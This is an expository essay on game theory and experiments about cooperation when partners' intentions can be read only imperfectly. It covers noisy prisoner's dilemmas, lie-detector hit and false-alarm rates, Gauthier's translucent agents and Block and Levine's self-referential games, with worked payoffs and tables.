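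The researchers calculated what each strategy would earn against the estimated mixture of strategies. In the low-return game, permanent defection did best when intentions were hidden, earning 3.7 points. When intentions were visible, it earned 4.1, less than the 5.5 earned by grim trigger or tit-for-tat applied to intentions. In the high-return game, grim trigger earned 37.6 points when applied to intentions but 25.9, almost a third less, when applied to acts, even though partners mostly overlooked accidents.

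How subjects understood the slips may have mattered too. An earlier experiment by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth found that random payoffs slowed learning, even though players could see each other's choices. Rand and colleagues suspected that a reversed move looks more like an accident than a lottery over payoffs does. They asked 96 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how intentional a bad outcome was after someone chose to cooperate. The average was 2.27 when the instructions described the computer changing the player's choice, and 3.33 when they described a choice between two lotteries with the same odds. People may therefore be slower to excuse bad luck when a choice is openly a gamble, such as an investment, than when something has visibly gone wrong.

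### Forgiven attempts and punished accidents

Some subjects took outcomes into account, in opposite ways at the two returns. At the high return, an estimated 19% played a tolerant tit-for-tat, which retaliates only if the partner both meant to defect and did, so a partner who tried to defect but cooperated by accident went unpunished. Rand and colleagues suggest that when cooperation is valuable, players may use such an accident to signal that they are willing to cooperate. The evidence from individual choices is weaker. After an attempted defection, subjects cooperated 36% of the time if the attempt had failed and 28% if it had succeeded, a difference that wasn't significant.

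At the low return, an estimated 15% were punitive. They counted an accidental defection as a defection, gave no credit for accidental cooperation, and punished for two rounds after two bad rounds in a row. Individual choices clearly confirm that subjects at the low return reacted to accidental defections. The researchers offer two explanations and can't tell which is right. Subjects may have disliked earning less than their partner, even by accident, or they may have feared that the partner, expecting to be misunderstood, would start to defect.

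The two exceptions affect the error rates differently. A tolerant player misses the one attempted defection in eight that fails, so h falls from 1 to 7/8. Because f stays at zero, this requires only a little more patience. A player who punished every accidental defection would have a false alarm rate of 1/8. The punitive subjects kept theirs much lower by waiting for two bad rounds in a row, which happens by accident in only one of every 64 pairs of rounds.

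This may be why neither habit reduced earnings much. The tolerant strategy earned 37.5 points, compared with 37.7 for intention-based tit-for-tat, and the punitive one earned 5.2, compared with 5.5. Subjects did not unlearn these habits either. The estimated share who combined intentions with outcomes rose from 9% in the first four games to 19% in the last four at the low return, and from 4% to 19% at the high one.

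### Intentions that players only announce

Outside a laboratory, people mostly learn what others intended by being told, and what they are told may be a lie. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, studied this case with 312 participants in Nottingham. The slip rate was again 1/8 and the chance of another round 7/8. In the treatments with communication, each player chose a move and had to send one of two messages, "I chose A" or "I chose B". The partner saw the message and the resulting act, but never the true choice.

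The low-return game had the same payoffs as the one used by Rand and colleagues. In Arechar and colleagues' high-return game, each player earned 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2, so cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost the cooperator.

Most messages were true, 78% at the high return and 68% at the low one. The share was higher at the high return because players cooperated more and so had less to lie about. Nearly everyone lied at least once, and almost all the lies came from players who defected and claimed to have cooperated. Players who defected admitted it about 60% of the time in both games, though less than half the time when it was their first defection against that partner.

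| Share of choices intended as cooperation | Low return | High return |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rounds, no messages | 39% | 47% |
| Opening rounds, with messages | 28% | 60% |
| All rounds, no messages | 25% | 33% |
| All rounds, with messages | 21% | 44% |

Messages increased cooperation at the high return and appeared to reduce it at the low one. The increase was significant both in opening rounds and over all rounds. The evidence for the decrease is weaker, since the fall was only marginally significant in opening rounds and could easily be chance over all rounds. At the low return, seeing true intentions had raised cooperation from 32% to 60% at Harvard, while announced intentions produced no measurable increase in Nottingham. The two groups of subjects differed, but the payoffs and slip rate were the same.

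A lie's chance of being believed depends on the return to cooperation. Messages don't change the payoffs and, as Arechar and colleagues point out, don't create new equilibria in pure strategies. At the high return, grim trigger applied to acts is already an equilibrium, but a risky one. If all other players either follow it or always defect, following it pays only when at least about 57% of them follow it too. Players therefore have to guess how many others will cooperate, and mostly honest messages can make them more confident that enough will. At the low return, always defecting pays better even if everyone else follows grim trigger, so a claim to have meant well isn't credible. The researchers suggest that such claims may even have made players more suspicious.

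The participants' earnings fit this explanation. At the low return, those who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 points per round, compared with 0.24 for the rest. At the high return, those who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the rest. But profit doesn't fully explain honesty, because the few players at the high return who always defected and always lied did about as well as the cooperators. Arechar and colleagues suggest that lying may cause psychological discomfort.

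When players defected and claimed it was an accident, the claim was usually false, even though most messages were true. In 44 of every 100 choices at the high return, players meant to cooperate and said so, and slips turned five or six of these into defections. In another 22, players meant to defect but claimed otherwise, and 19 of these came out as defections. Only about a quarter of the players who defected and claimed an accident were telling the truth, and at the low return the share was 8%.

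Players' responses to an excuse depended on what the partner had done in the round before. At the high return, if the partner had cooperated and said so in that round, 52% of players cooperated after a defection with an excuse, compared with 29% after an admitted defection. If the partner had made the same excuse for a defection in that round, only 16% cooperated.

If an admission counts as a flag, the messages identified about 60% of intended defections (h = 0.6) and wrongly flagged very few cooperators. With payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, a signal with those rates would support cooperation with little loss if the sender couldn't influence it. But a player who plans to exploit a partner also chooses the message, and can reduce the hit rate to zero by lying. Only the chance of detection after a lie deters such a player, so the average honesty of other defectors doesn't help.

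### When a kind intention can't be shown

In all these games, players had a selfish reason to care about a partner's intention, because it helped them predict the next round. That reason disappears in a single encounter. Many people still respond to intentions, though they give more weight to results. Rand and colleagues calculated from a one-shot experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine that about 28% of subjects rewarded a good intention whatever the outcome, and a further 31% rewarded it only if the outcome was also good.

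Chan and Wolk tested the effect of visible intentions in a gift exchange game in which part of a gift could be lost by chance. Some recipients learned only what had arrived, others only what the sender had sent, and a third group learned what had arrived and whether there had been a loss. Recipients reciprocated more in the two treatments that revealed the sender's intention.

People have less reason to be kind if they know that their kind intention may go unrecognised. Toussaert (2017), in *Intention-based reciprocity and signaling of intentions*, examined this with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust something to another, who can then honour or exploit that trust. To add noise, a computer sometimes replaced the first player's decision with a random one, so a trusting move might not have been the player's own. Toussaert varied how credibly the first player could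 signal trust, and found that noise made it harder for trust to begin and made players' beliefs more pessimistic. This harm can arise without any retaliation. But individuals responded very differently to changes in what they could see, which Toussaert cautions could limit what greater transparency achieves.

When subjects in the experiments by Rand and colleagues and by Chan and Wolk learned a partner's intention, the experimenter showed them the true one, so their reading had a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0. People who have to judge intentions from a face or a record can misread them, and retaliation can then start again.

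## Reading a partner's strategy with an imperfect lie detector

Two strangers who will never meet again can't punish each other for a broken promise. But if each has some chance of detecting the other's strategy before acting, a player who plans to defect risks losing the partner's cooperation in that same encounter. How accurate the readings must be to deter defection depends on whether they sometimes give no result or sometimes give a wrong one.

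### Readings that can fail but not mislead

Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, studied a game in which players talk before they act. Each player first chooses a strategy, which they can't change later. Then they talk, and each learns the other's strategy with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. Finally, they act as their strategies prescribe for what they have learned. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

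The simplest cooperative strategy in the model is called "nice". A nice player cooperates after learning that the partner is also nice and defects otherwise, including when it learns nothing. If conversations always revealed the truth (p = 1), being nice would do at least as well as always cooperating or always defecting, against a partner using any of the three strategies. If conversations often fail, two nice players rarely both cooperate. With p = 0.2 and independent readings, they do so in only 4% of meetings.

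Giving unreadable partners the benefit of the doubt works better. Suppose both players cooperate unless they learn that the other has a different strategy. They then always cooperate and get 3. A player who always defects instead gets 4 if the partner learns nothing and 1 if the partner finds out, which averages

4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p.

This is no more than 3 once p is at least 1/3, so conversations can fail two times out of three without any loss of cooperation. As with noisy detection, misses do not harm honest players when there are no false alarms.

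If p is below 1/3, defectors can exploit players who always give the benefit of the doubt, but players can still give it some of the time. Let q be the probability that a player cooperates after learning nothing. Two players who follow this rule each cooperate with probability p + q(1 − p) and average 1 + 2[p + q(1 − p)]. Someone who always defects against such a player averages 1 + 3q(1 − p), so defecting brings no gain as long as q is at most 2p/(1 − p). At that limit each player cooperates with probability 3p, and both cooperate in (3p)² of meetings. With p = 0.2, players cooperate with half of the partners they can't read, and both cooperate in 36% of meetings, compared with 4% if they never cooperated after learning nothing. Bachi and colleagues prove that no symmetric equilibrium achieves more joint cooperation when the two readings are independent.

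In general, the paper's threshold for full cooperation is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the payoff from mutual defection. With payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the threshold is 1/5. This is also the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains cooperation under perfect observation. The two thresholds match because in both cases a defector gives up 5 points for a weighted average of 6 and 1. With inspection, the weight on 1 is the chance that the partner finds out before acting, and with grim trigger it is the weight of the later rounds.

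### Adding false alarms

Nervous people can look dishonest, so it is generous to assume that a reading is always either right or absent. Block and Levine work through a one-shot example in which honest players sometimes set off the warning. When both players have committed to the code "cooperate unless there is a warning", each gets a false warning with probability f. If one player always defects instead, the codes differ and the partner gets a warning with probability h.

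Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 5. Two players who follow the code each cooperate with probability 1 − f, so each averages

1 + (5 − 1)(1 − f) = 5 − 4f.

A player who always defects pays nothing and receives the 5 points only if the partner gets no warning:

1 + 5(1 − h) = 6 − 5h.

Defecting doesn't pay if 5 − 4f is at least 6 − 5h, which gives Block and Levine's condition:

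h ≥ 1/5 + 4f/5.

When f is 0, the threshold is again 1/5. With f = 0.05, the hit rate must be at least 0.24, and the players average 4.8. With f = 0.5, a hit rate of 0.6 is enough, so a detector only slightly better than a coin toss can still deter defection, but the players would then average 3, losing half of the gain from cooperation.

False alarms destroy cooperation directly. They also weaken deterrence, because a player who often faces suspicion anyway has less to lose by defecting. Even at f = 0.05, exactly one of two honest players gets a false warning in about 10% of meetings. That player defects and gets 6, while the other cooperates and gets 0.

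Misses still don't affect what honest players earn. Once the hit rate is high enough to deter everyone, raising it further doesn't increase their earnings unless they use the extra accuracy to react less often.

### Inspection and monitoring at the same error rates

Players with a good detector don't need to act on every warning. Suppose their code tells them to hold a lottery after each one and defect only with probability x. Honest players then average 5 − 4fx, and a player who always defects averages 6 − 5hx. The smallest x that deters defection is

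x = 1/(5h − 4f),

and the loss compared with full cooperation is

4f/(5h − 4f).

Block and Levine use a similar lottery in their appendix for a different purpose. They don't derive this loss or compare it with the loss under monitoring, so the figures below extend their example and are not their results. The comparison is with f/(h − f), the loss when partners see a public signal of each other's conduct and punish jointly.

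| False alarm rate f | Hit rate h | Share of warnings acted on | Loss with inspection | Loss with noisy detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 23% | 0.047 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 28% | 0.111 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 91% | 0.364 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Deterrence fails | – | 0.111 |

Where both methods work, inspection reduces the loss by a fifth or somewhat more. The difference arises because a player who wrongly distrusts an honest partner deprives that partner of 5 points but keeps the 1 point they would have given up by cooperating, whereas nobody gains anything from a false alarm when partners punish jointly. Without that 1-point gain, the loss from inspection would be exactly f/(h − f).

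The accuracy of the signal matters much more than what it is about. Partners who rely on noisy detection with f = 0.1 and h = 0.8 lose 0.143 points per round. Equally accurate inspection would reduce the loss to 0.111, while detection with f = 0.05 and h = 0.9 would reduce it to 0.059.

The other advantage of inspection is that it lets a player who gets a warning withhold cooperation before any harm is done. With h = 0.9, a player who acts on every warning averages a payoff of 0.9 against someone who always defects, whereas one who always cooperates gets 0.

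The lottery removes much of this protection. If players with f = 0.05 and h = 0.9 act on only 23% of warnings, they average 0.21 against such a partner. A group choosing a common rule would therefore have to consider how many people defect regardless of deterrence. At these error rates, acting on every warning becomes the better rule once such people make up more than about 18% of the population.

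Inspection is also limited in a single meeting, because a player can threaten to withhold at most one round's cooperation. A signal that catches 10% of defectors and flags 1% of cooperators is then too weak to deter defection, since defecting gains 1 point and the risk of being flagged takes away only half a point. The same signal is strong enough for long-term partners who punish jointly, provided δ is at least 0.74, because they can threaten the loss of many rounds' cooperation.

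### Gauthier's translucent agents

These calculations assume that almost everybody else already cooperates. David Gauthier asked in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) what kind of person does best when the population is mixed. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) describes the two types. *Straightforward maximisers* do whatever serves them best at the time, even if that means breaking an agreement. *Constrained maximisers* are prepared to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them more, but only with people they expect to do the same.

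Gauthier first supposes that everyone's type is transparent. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Constrained maximisers get 5 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet a straightforward maximiser, so if r is their share of the population, they average 1 + 4r. Straightforward maximisers always get 1, because nobody cooperates with them. Constrained maximisers therefore do better on average as long as there is more than one of them.

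He then weakens transparency to *translucency*, meaning that others can judge a person's type better than by guessing but not with certainty. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability 1 − f and mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own with probability 1 − h. Compared with universal defection, a constrained maximiser gains 4 points from each successful meeting with another and loses 1 point whenever a straightforward maximiser takes advantage. This averages

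1 + 4r(1 − f) − (1 − r)(1 − h).

A straightforward maximiser gains 5 points from each constrained maximiser who is fooled, and averages

1 + 5r(1 − h).

For these payoffs, Gauthier's inequality for when the constrained maximiser does better becomes

(1 − f)/(1 − h) > 1 + 1/(4r).

The left side is how many times more likely constrained maximisers are to trust one another than to trust an impostor, and the right side is the value this ratio must exceed, given how common constrained maximisers are. If everybody else is a constrained maximiser (r = 1), the ratio must exceed 1.25, which is Block and Levine's condition in another form.

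Suppose f = 0.1 and h = 0.8, so that the ratio is 4.5.

| | Half are constrained maximisers | One in twenty is |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio required | 1.5 | 6 |
| Constrained maximiser's average | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| Straightforward maximiser's average | 1.50 | 1.05 |

With the same detector, constrained maximisers do much better in the first population and slightly worse in the second. They are rare in the second, so nearly everybody they meet is a potential exploiter and they have few chances to make up for their mistakes. There they gain 0.18 points per meeting from cooperating with each other but lose 0.19 to impostors, so they would do better never to trust anyone.

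Which kind of error matters more also depends on how many people cooperate. Among people who nearly all cooperate, false alarms cause the loss, and misses matter only for deterrence. When one person in twenty is a constrained maximiser, misses matter more. Raising the hit rate from 0.8 to just over 0.85 would then raise the ratio enough, whereas eliminating false alarms altogether would raise it only from 4.5 to 5, which is still too low.

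*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, such as when one constrained maximiser trusts another who misreads her and defects. With payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, this doesn't change the averages, because constrained maximisers misread each other as often as they are misread. The averages would change in games where a lone defection lowers the pair's total payoff by more or less than it does here.

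Franssen also argues that the refined argument fails as an account of strategic choice. Because it treats r as fixed, it may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population of people following simple rules. Mintoff describes a similar objection, that Gauthier lets people respond to each other when deciding whether to cooperate but not when deciding what kind of person to be.

With f = 0.1 and h = 0.8, the inequality implies that constrained maximisers do better when they make up more than 1/14 of the population, or about 7%. This share is a tipping point if people gradually switch to whichever type earns more. A population that starts above it moves towards general cooperation, and one that starts below it moves towards general defection. An imperfect detector can therefore sustain existing cooperation without being good enough to start it.

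### What the detector has to recognise

Seeing that somebody is a constrained maximiser doesn't by itself settle what they will do. Suppose, as Mintoff does, that A will cooperate if and only if A expects B to, and B will cooperate if and only if B expects A to. Both could know all this and still not know whether to cooperate, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent with their dispositions.

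Defining constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with other constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second and knowing what the other person has done. Constrained maximisers would then be people who have this trait and cooperate with anyone they believe has it too.

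Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, asks why Gauthier considers only two types of player. There are four ways to respond to two types, since a player could also cooperate with both or only with straightforward maximisers. A complete strategy would then have to specify a response to each of these four, which makes sixteen possible strategies, and so on. A set of strategies can never contain every possible way of responding to its own members, so even with flawless detectors, players can't have both a free choice of strategy and a perfect view of each other's. Bachi and colleagues prove the same for their own game and avoid the problem by limiting which strategies players can choose.

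Wärneryd instead limits what players can see. Each player learns only which of two groups the partner's strategy belongs to, and each strategy prescribes one action towards each group. The first group contains all strategies that prescribe cooperation with the first group, and the second contains the rest. If two players both use the strategy of cooperating with the first group and defecting against the second, their strategies belong to the first group, so they cooperate with each other, and neither gains by changing strategy.

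A coarse reading of this kind can be more useful than a detailed one. Bachi and colleagues' players cooperate only with partners whose strategy exactly matches their own. A player who trusts half of all unreadable partners would therefore defect against a partner they recognise as trusting only a third, even though both are well disposed. In Wärneryd's example, a player needs to know only how the partner plans to treat a cooperator, which is close to the trait Campbell proposed.

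However, a coarse reading may let unconditional cooperators into the first group. They do as well as conditional cooperators while no one defects, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. As they become more common, a defector can gain more, because they would cooperate even after a correct warning.

### Emotions as signals

Defectors benefit from looking like cooperators, so translucency needs an explanation. The economist Robert Frank proposed one in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Bachi and colleagues' summary, he regards emotions as commitment devices. Love, anger and the desire for revenge can make people act against their own interests. For instance, someone with a fierce temper may pursue a cheat even when doing so costs more than the amount stolen, and people who know this will be more reluctant to cheat that person.

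An emotion can influence what others do only if they notice it and believe it is real. Frank argues that emotions are visible and hard to fake, so people can judge from someone's face and behaviour what that person is disposed to do. Wärneryd adds that natural selection favoured physical traits that reliably signal a person's disposition. Supporters of this theory cite the psychologist Paul Ekman, who reported that lying is difficult because some facial expressions are beyond conscious control.

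Frank also reported experiments in which people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma. After 30 minutes of conversation, they predicted their partner's choice quite accurately, and about 84% made the same choice they expected from their partner. People who had only 10 minutes predicted less accurately and cooperated less. This pattern fits the theory, but a longer conversation also gives people time to grow fond of each other, which would increase cooperation even if they couldn't read each other's character.

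Bachi and colleagues cite further evidence from a television show in which pairs of contestants talked for several minutes and then chose whether to share their winnings or try to take everything. Contestants cooperated 42% of the time. If their choices had been unrelated, both would have cooperated in 17.6% of pairs, but both did in 21%. The correlation was 0.14, so if contestants were reading each other, they did it poorly. Partners also faced the same stakes, which could make their choices alike even if neither could read the other. In a similar show, researchers found that cooperation fell as the stakes rose.

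Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects the whole idea. He says that game theorists call it the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and that Charles Darwin rejected it in his book on the expression of emotions. As evidence, he points to the many newspaper reports of successful deceit.

Those reports show that h is less than 1, but cooperation can survive a much lower hit rate. If f = 0.1 and nearly everybody else cooperates, a detector that misses 72% of defectors still makes defection unprofitable. We can also learn little from newspapers about how often people decide not to cheat because they expect somebody to detect their intentions.

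Wärneryd's evolutionary objection is more serious. Suppose every conditional cooperator had a green beard and nobody else did. They would all trust a defector who happened to grow one, and the defector could exploit them. Green-bearded defectors would therefore multiply until the beard no longer identified cooperators. The same reasoning applies to a sincere smile or any other signal that a defector could come to imitate.

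Imitation lowers the hit rate h until defectors trigger warnings no more often than cooperators do. Once h equals f, no reaction to the warnings can deter defection. Defectors also have a strong incentive to imitate, because each 0.1 drop in h gains them half a point per meeting with a conditional cooperator who acts on every warning. The cooperator loses only a tenth of a point.

Cooperators would benefit from new signals that are harder to copy, so the outcome depends on how hard each signal is to imitate. Frank's theory requires that some signals have remained hard or impossible to fake. The green-beard argument is a reason to require evidence of this for each signal, but it doesn't rule out such signals.

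### Believing that others can tell

People may cooperate because they think others can see through them, whether or not this is true. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) builds a model on this belief. A player who intends to cooperate but considers defecting believes there is a probability α that the partner will notice the change of plan and defect too. The player also believes that a partner who notices nothing will cooperate with probability β.

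Let b be the benefit that cooperation gives the partner and c its cost to the cooperator. The player expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if

αβb > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the product of α and β has to exceed 1/5. A player who is certain that the partner means to cooperate needs to believe only that the plan would leak more than one time in five, but this threshold rises to two in five if the player gives the partner even odds of cooperating. Fear of detection is therefore less able to keep people honest when they expect little cooperation from others. A shortage of constrained maximisers has a similar effect in Gauthier's inequality.

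The product αβ measures how much more likely the partner is to defect if the player does. In Block and Levine's terms this is h − f, so the condition becomes h − f > 1/5. This is slightly stricter than their own condition, because Capraro and Halpern's player incurs the cost of cooperating every time, whereas Block and Levine's players avoid it whenever they act on a false alarm.

The probabilities in the two models mean different things, however. In Block and Levine's example, h is how often the detector works, whereas α in Capraro and Halpern's model is only what the player believes, and the partner may have no way of detecting anything. Capraro and Halpern use their model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where players use computers and can't see each other's faces. They suggest that people are used to giving themselves away in daily life and expect the same to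 happen in the experiment.

The paper cites evidence that people overestimate how transparent they are. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich and his colleagues found that liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Pictures of watching eyes have led people to contribute more to shared funds and drop less litter, perhaps by making them feel more visible. If people generally overestimate their chance of being caught, a poor lie detector could deter more defection than its hit rate would justify.

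The model also explains a puzzling result by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In their experiments, 90% of players defected when they knew their partner's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. A partner who has already chosen can't react to a change of plan, so players no longer need to fear revealing one. But the model predicts that everyone will defect in that case, so the 10% who cooperated must have had some other motive.

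Capraro and Halpern show that the model predicts several other known patterns, such as more cooperation when its benefit is larger or its cost smaller. These patterns don't show that a fear of leaks is the cause, because a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns in the games Capraro and Halpern consider. They regard translucency as one of several likely causes and leave it to future experiments to find out whether people hold such beliefs and how large α is.

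Binmore also thinks that people bring habits from daily life into the laboratory, but the habits he means are norms suited to repeated dealings, where others can punish a defector later. Both explanations imply that cooperation should fall as players discover that nobody in the experiment can see through them or retaliate. Binmore cites two surveys of public goods experiments, which found that about 90% of subjects contribute nothing after enough practice. An exaggerated fear of detection may therefore deter people for a while, but it's unlikely to last where they can defect repeatedly and see that nothing happens.

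## Combining a weak reading of intentions with a record of conduct

Even a perfect record of conduct can't sustain cooperation when players know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Block and Levine show that a small chance of reading the partner's intentions before the first round can sustain cooperation even then.

### Why a record and a reading work better together

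In their repeated-game examples, each player gets one reading of the partner's code of conduct before play and then sees everything the partner does. The payoffs are again 5, 1, 6 and 0, all rounds count equally, and there are no false warnings (f = 0).

Suppose the game lasts two rounds. The code tells players to follow tit-for-tat, or to defect in both rounds if they get a warning. Two players who keep to it get 10 points each. A player who defects in both rounds gets at most 7, because an unwarned partner retaliates in the second. The record alone is enough to deter this. It can't deter someone who cooperates first and defects in the second round, which earns 11 points against an unwarned partner. But a warned partner defects from the start, leaving the cheat with 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. On average the cheat gets

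11(1 − h) + h = 11 − 10h,

which is no more than 10 if h is at least 1/10.

When f is 0, a single round requires a hit rate h of 1/5. A second round halves this to 1/10 because the cheat still gains 1 point but risks losing 10 instead of 5. Repetition doesn't help if players ignore the record. If unwarned players cooperated in both rounds regardless, a cheat could defect twice, gaining 2 points at the risk of losing 10, and h would again have to be 1/5.

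In a game of T rounds, Block and Levine's code prescribes grim trigger, or constant defection after a warning. The best way to cheat is to defect only in the last round, which gives

(1 − h)(5T + 1) + h(T − 1).

Keeping to the code gives 5T, so cheating doesn't pay if

h ≥ 1/(4T + 2)

for any T of 2 or more. Ten rounds require a hit rate of about 2.4%, and a hundred rounds about 0.25%. The gain from cheating remains 1 point however long the game is, while a warned partner withholds the benefits of the whole relationship.

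### False warnings in a long relationship

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that f is 0. If honest players sometimes get false warnings, the same code makes them defect for the whole relationship, and their partners retaliate from the second round on. Extending Block and Levine's example to independent false warnings, honest players average a total of

5T − (8T − 4)f + (4T − 4)f².

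A cheat still gets the same as before, so the condition for two or more rounds becomes

h ≥ [1 + (8T − 4)f − (4T − 4)f²]/(4T + 2).

| Rounds | Lowest h if f = 0 | Lowest h if f = 0.01 | Lowest h if f = 0.05 | Average payoff per round if f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.240 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.159 | 4.71 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 4.63 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 4.61 |

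When false warnings are possible, the required hit rate h no longer falls towards zero. However long the relationship, h has to be almost twice the false-warning rate f. Cooperation between two honest players breaks down if either gets a false warning, which happens with a probability of nearly 2f. A cheat can ignore warnings about the partner, so only the partner's reading can end the cooperation.

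The loss per round also grows, from 4f in a single meeting to almost 8f in a long relationship. A low threshold for h is therefore a poor guide to how well honest players do. A detector with f = 0.05 and h = 0.12 can deter cheating over ten rounds, but honest players lose 3.7 points in total, while a player who cheated in the last round would have gained only 1.

### Rare penalties for the suspected player

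In a long relationship, players can threaten a loss much larger than the 1 point a cheat can gain, so they can carry out the threat less often. Suppose f = 0.1, h = 0.3 and the game lasts 100 rounds. Players who act on every warning lose about 76 points each on average. If they instead act on each warning with a probability of only 2.4%, they still deter cheating, and the average loss falls to 1.9 points over the whole game.

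The lottery can't help if h is less than about twice f, because it reduces the effect of false and correct warnings alike. Punishing a partner by ending cooperation also hurts the punisher, so players would rather ignore their warnings. Block and Levine explain in the 2012 version of their paper that a player would accept a small risk of being punished to avoid carrying out a punishment that hurts the punisher. The punishment must therefore fall mainly on the suspect.

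In the prisoner's dilemma, A can penalize B without losing points itself. Suppose A gets a warning about B and announces it. For the next four rounds A defects while B cooperates, then both defect once, and after that they cooperate again. A gets 25 points over the five rounds, the same as from cooperation, while B gets 1 and so loses 24. B accepts the penalty because refusing would trigger permanent defection, which would lose B more points if enough rounds remain.

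With f = 0.1 and h = 0.15, ending cooperation could never deter a cheat. The five-round penalty can, if players impose it after five out of six warnings. A suspect then loses an average of 20 points per warning. Honest players lose 2 points on average and cheats lose 3, and the extra point cancels the gain from cheating. A slightly higher chance of the penalty would make cheating strictly worse than honest play. Over 100 rounds, honest players average 4.98.

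A has no reason to invent a warning, since A gains nothing from the penalty. Planning to invent one would also breach the code, which would raise A's own chance of being flagged from 0.1 to 0.15. The total loss in this example is f/(h − f), the same expression as for noisy detection with joint punishment, but players lose it once here rather than in every round.

### From near-equilibria to exact equilibria

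So far we have assumed that players have a perfect record of one another's conduct. Block and Levine's main theorem covers games in which each player sees only private, noisy signals of what the others do. Exact equilibria in such games are hard to construct because a player often does better by ignoring a bad signal that nobody else has seen.

Near-equilibria are easier to find. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by departing alone. *An Approximate Folk Theorem with Imperfect Private Information* (Fudenberg and Levine 2008, first published in 1991) showed that patient players can reach a wide range of payoffs in an ε-equilibrium, with ε approaching zero as δ approaches 1. Some temptation remains, because a player who has been lucky and knows that the partner has seen very favourable signals can get away with behaving badly for a while.

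Block and Levine use the reading to remove that temptation. The players start with a communication phase, in which anyone who has received a warning reports it through a pattern of actions. If the reports point to one player, a lottery decides whether everyone switches to a different near-equilibrium, which is worse for the suspect but almost as good for the others. The communication phase has a fixed length, so it barely reduces the payoffs of very patient players.

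Let D be the *detection advantage*, the least amount by which departing from the code raises the probability of a warning. In the notation used here it is the lowest possible value of h − f. Let P be the cost of the penalty to the suspect and r the probability that the lottery comes up. A departure gains at most about ε and adds about DrP to the expected penalty, so r has to be large enough for DrP to exceed ε. But r must also be small, because the construction breaks down when two lotteries come up at once, and the cost of that grows with r². Both requirements can hold if, roughly,

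(DP)² > 4Kε,

where K depends only on the number of players and the range of payoffs. In the proof, P is at least the cube root of the temptation in the original near-equilibrium. If the temptation is a millionth of a point, for example, the penalty is at least a hundredth. As δ approaches 1 the temptation shrinks faster than the penalty, so any fixed D above zero is eventually enough.

The result is a *strict* equilibrium, in which any player who deviates is worse off. It does not require players to be perfectly indifferent between actions, as many exact equilibria with private signals do. Payoffs stay close to those of the original near-equilibrium because the players rarely impose penalties.

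The theorem guarantees cooperation only for very patient players. With two players, payoffs between 0 and 6, D = 0.1 and a penalty of one point per round, the formula requires ε to be below about a millionth of a point. The bound is crude, and the five-round penalty works under much milder conditions when the record is perfect. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible with weak readings, but gives little idea of how long real partners would have to stay together.

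It also makes several assumptions about the players and what they can see:

- Players choose their codes before play and can't change them after seeing a reading.
- For every player, at least one other player has a detection advantage of at least D over any departure from the code. D must not shrink as the game gets longer.
- Players are patient enough for the communication phase and the remaining temptations to matter little.
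- Players can pass on what they saw, even if one of the others tries to stop them. With two players this condition holds automatically.
- The payoffs they aim for are better for everyone than some form of mutual punishment, and any profitable departure from the actions that produce them changes the signals somebody receives.

The second assumption is the most demanding. The minimum detectability D must hold even for a player who changes only what they would do in one rare situation, not just for one who plans to defect throughout. Block and Levine's 2012 version suggests a noisy reader that compares randomly chosen lines of another program with its own. If such a reader checked 10 lines of a 1,000-line program, it would find a single altered line 1% of the time. In a 10,000-line program, the chance would fall to 0.1%, so D would shrink as strategies became more complex.

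### When the reading arrives

*Essays on Self-Referential Games* (Block, 2014) examines games in which players get their readings during play. In finitely repeated games, sufficiently patient players can cooperate even if the reading arrives just before the last round, provided it is accurate enough. Earlier readings can be weaker when there are no false warnings. If the reading comes at the very start, the required hit rate approaches zero as the game gets longer.

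When readings can be wrong, however, players lose more by acting on them early. This trade-off appears in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma if players who get a warning defect from then on.

| Rounds left when players act on the reading | Lowest h if f = 0 | Lowest h if f = 0.05 | Total loss to an honest player if f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.112 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 1.76 |
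| 2 | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.20 |

Players with a detector good enough for the last row should wait until the last round to act on the reading, even if they get it at the start. They lose only a fifth of a point over the whole relationship, because the record protects them in the first nine rounds. Block points out that players may delay punishment for this reason.

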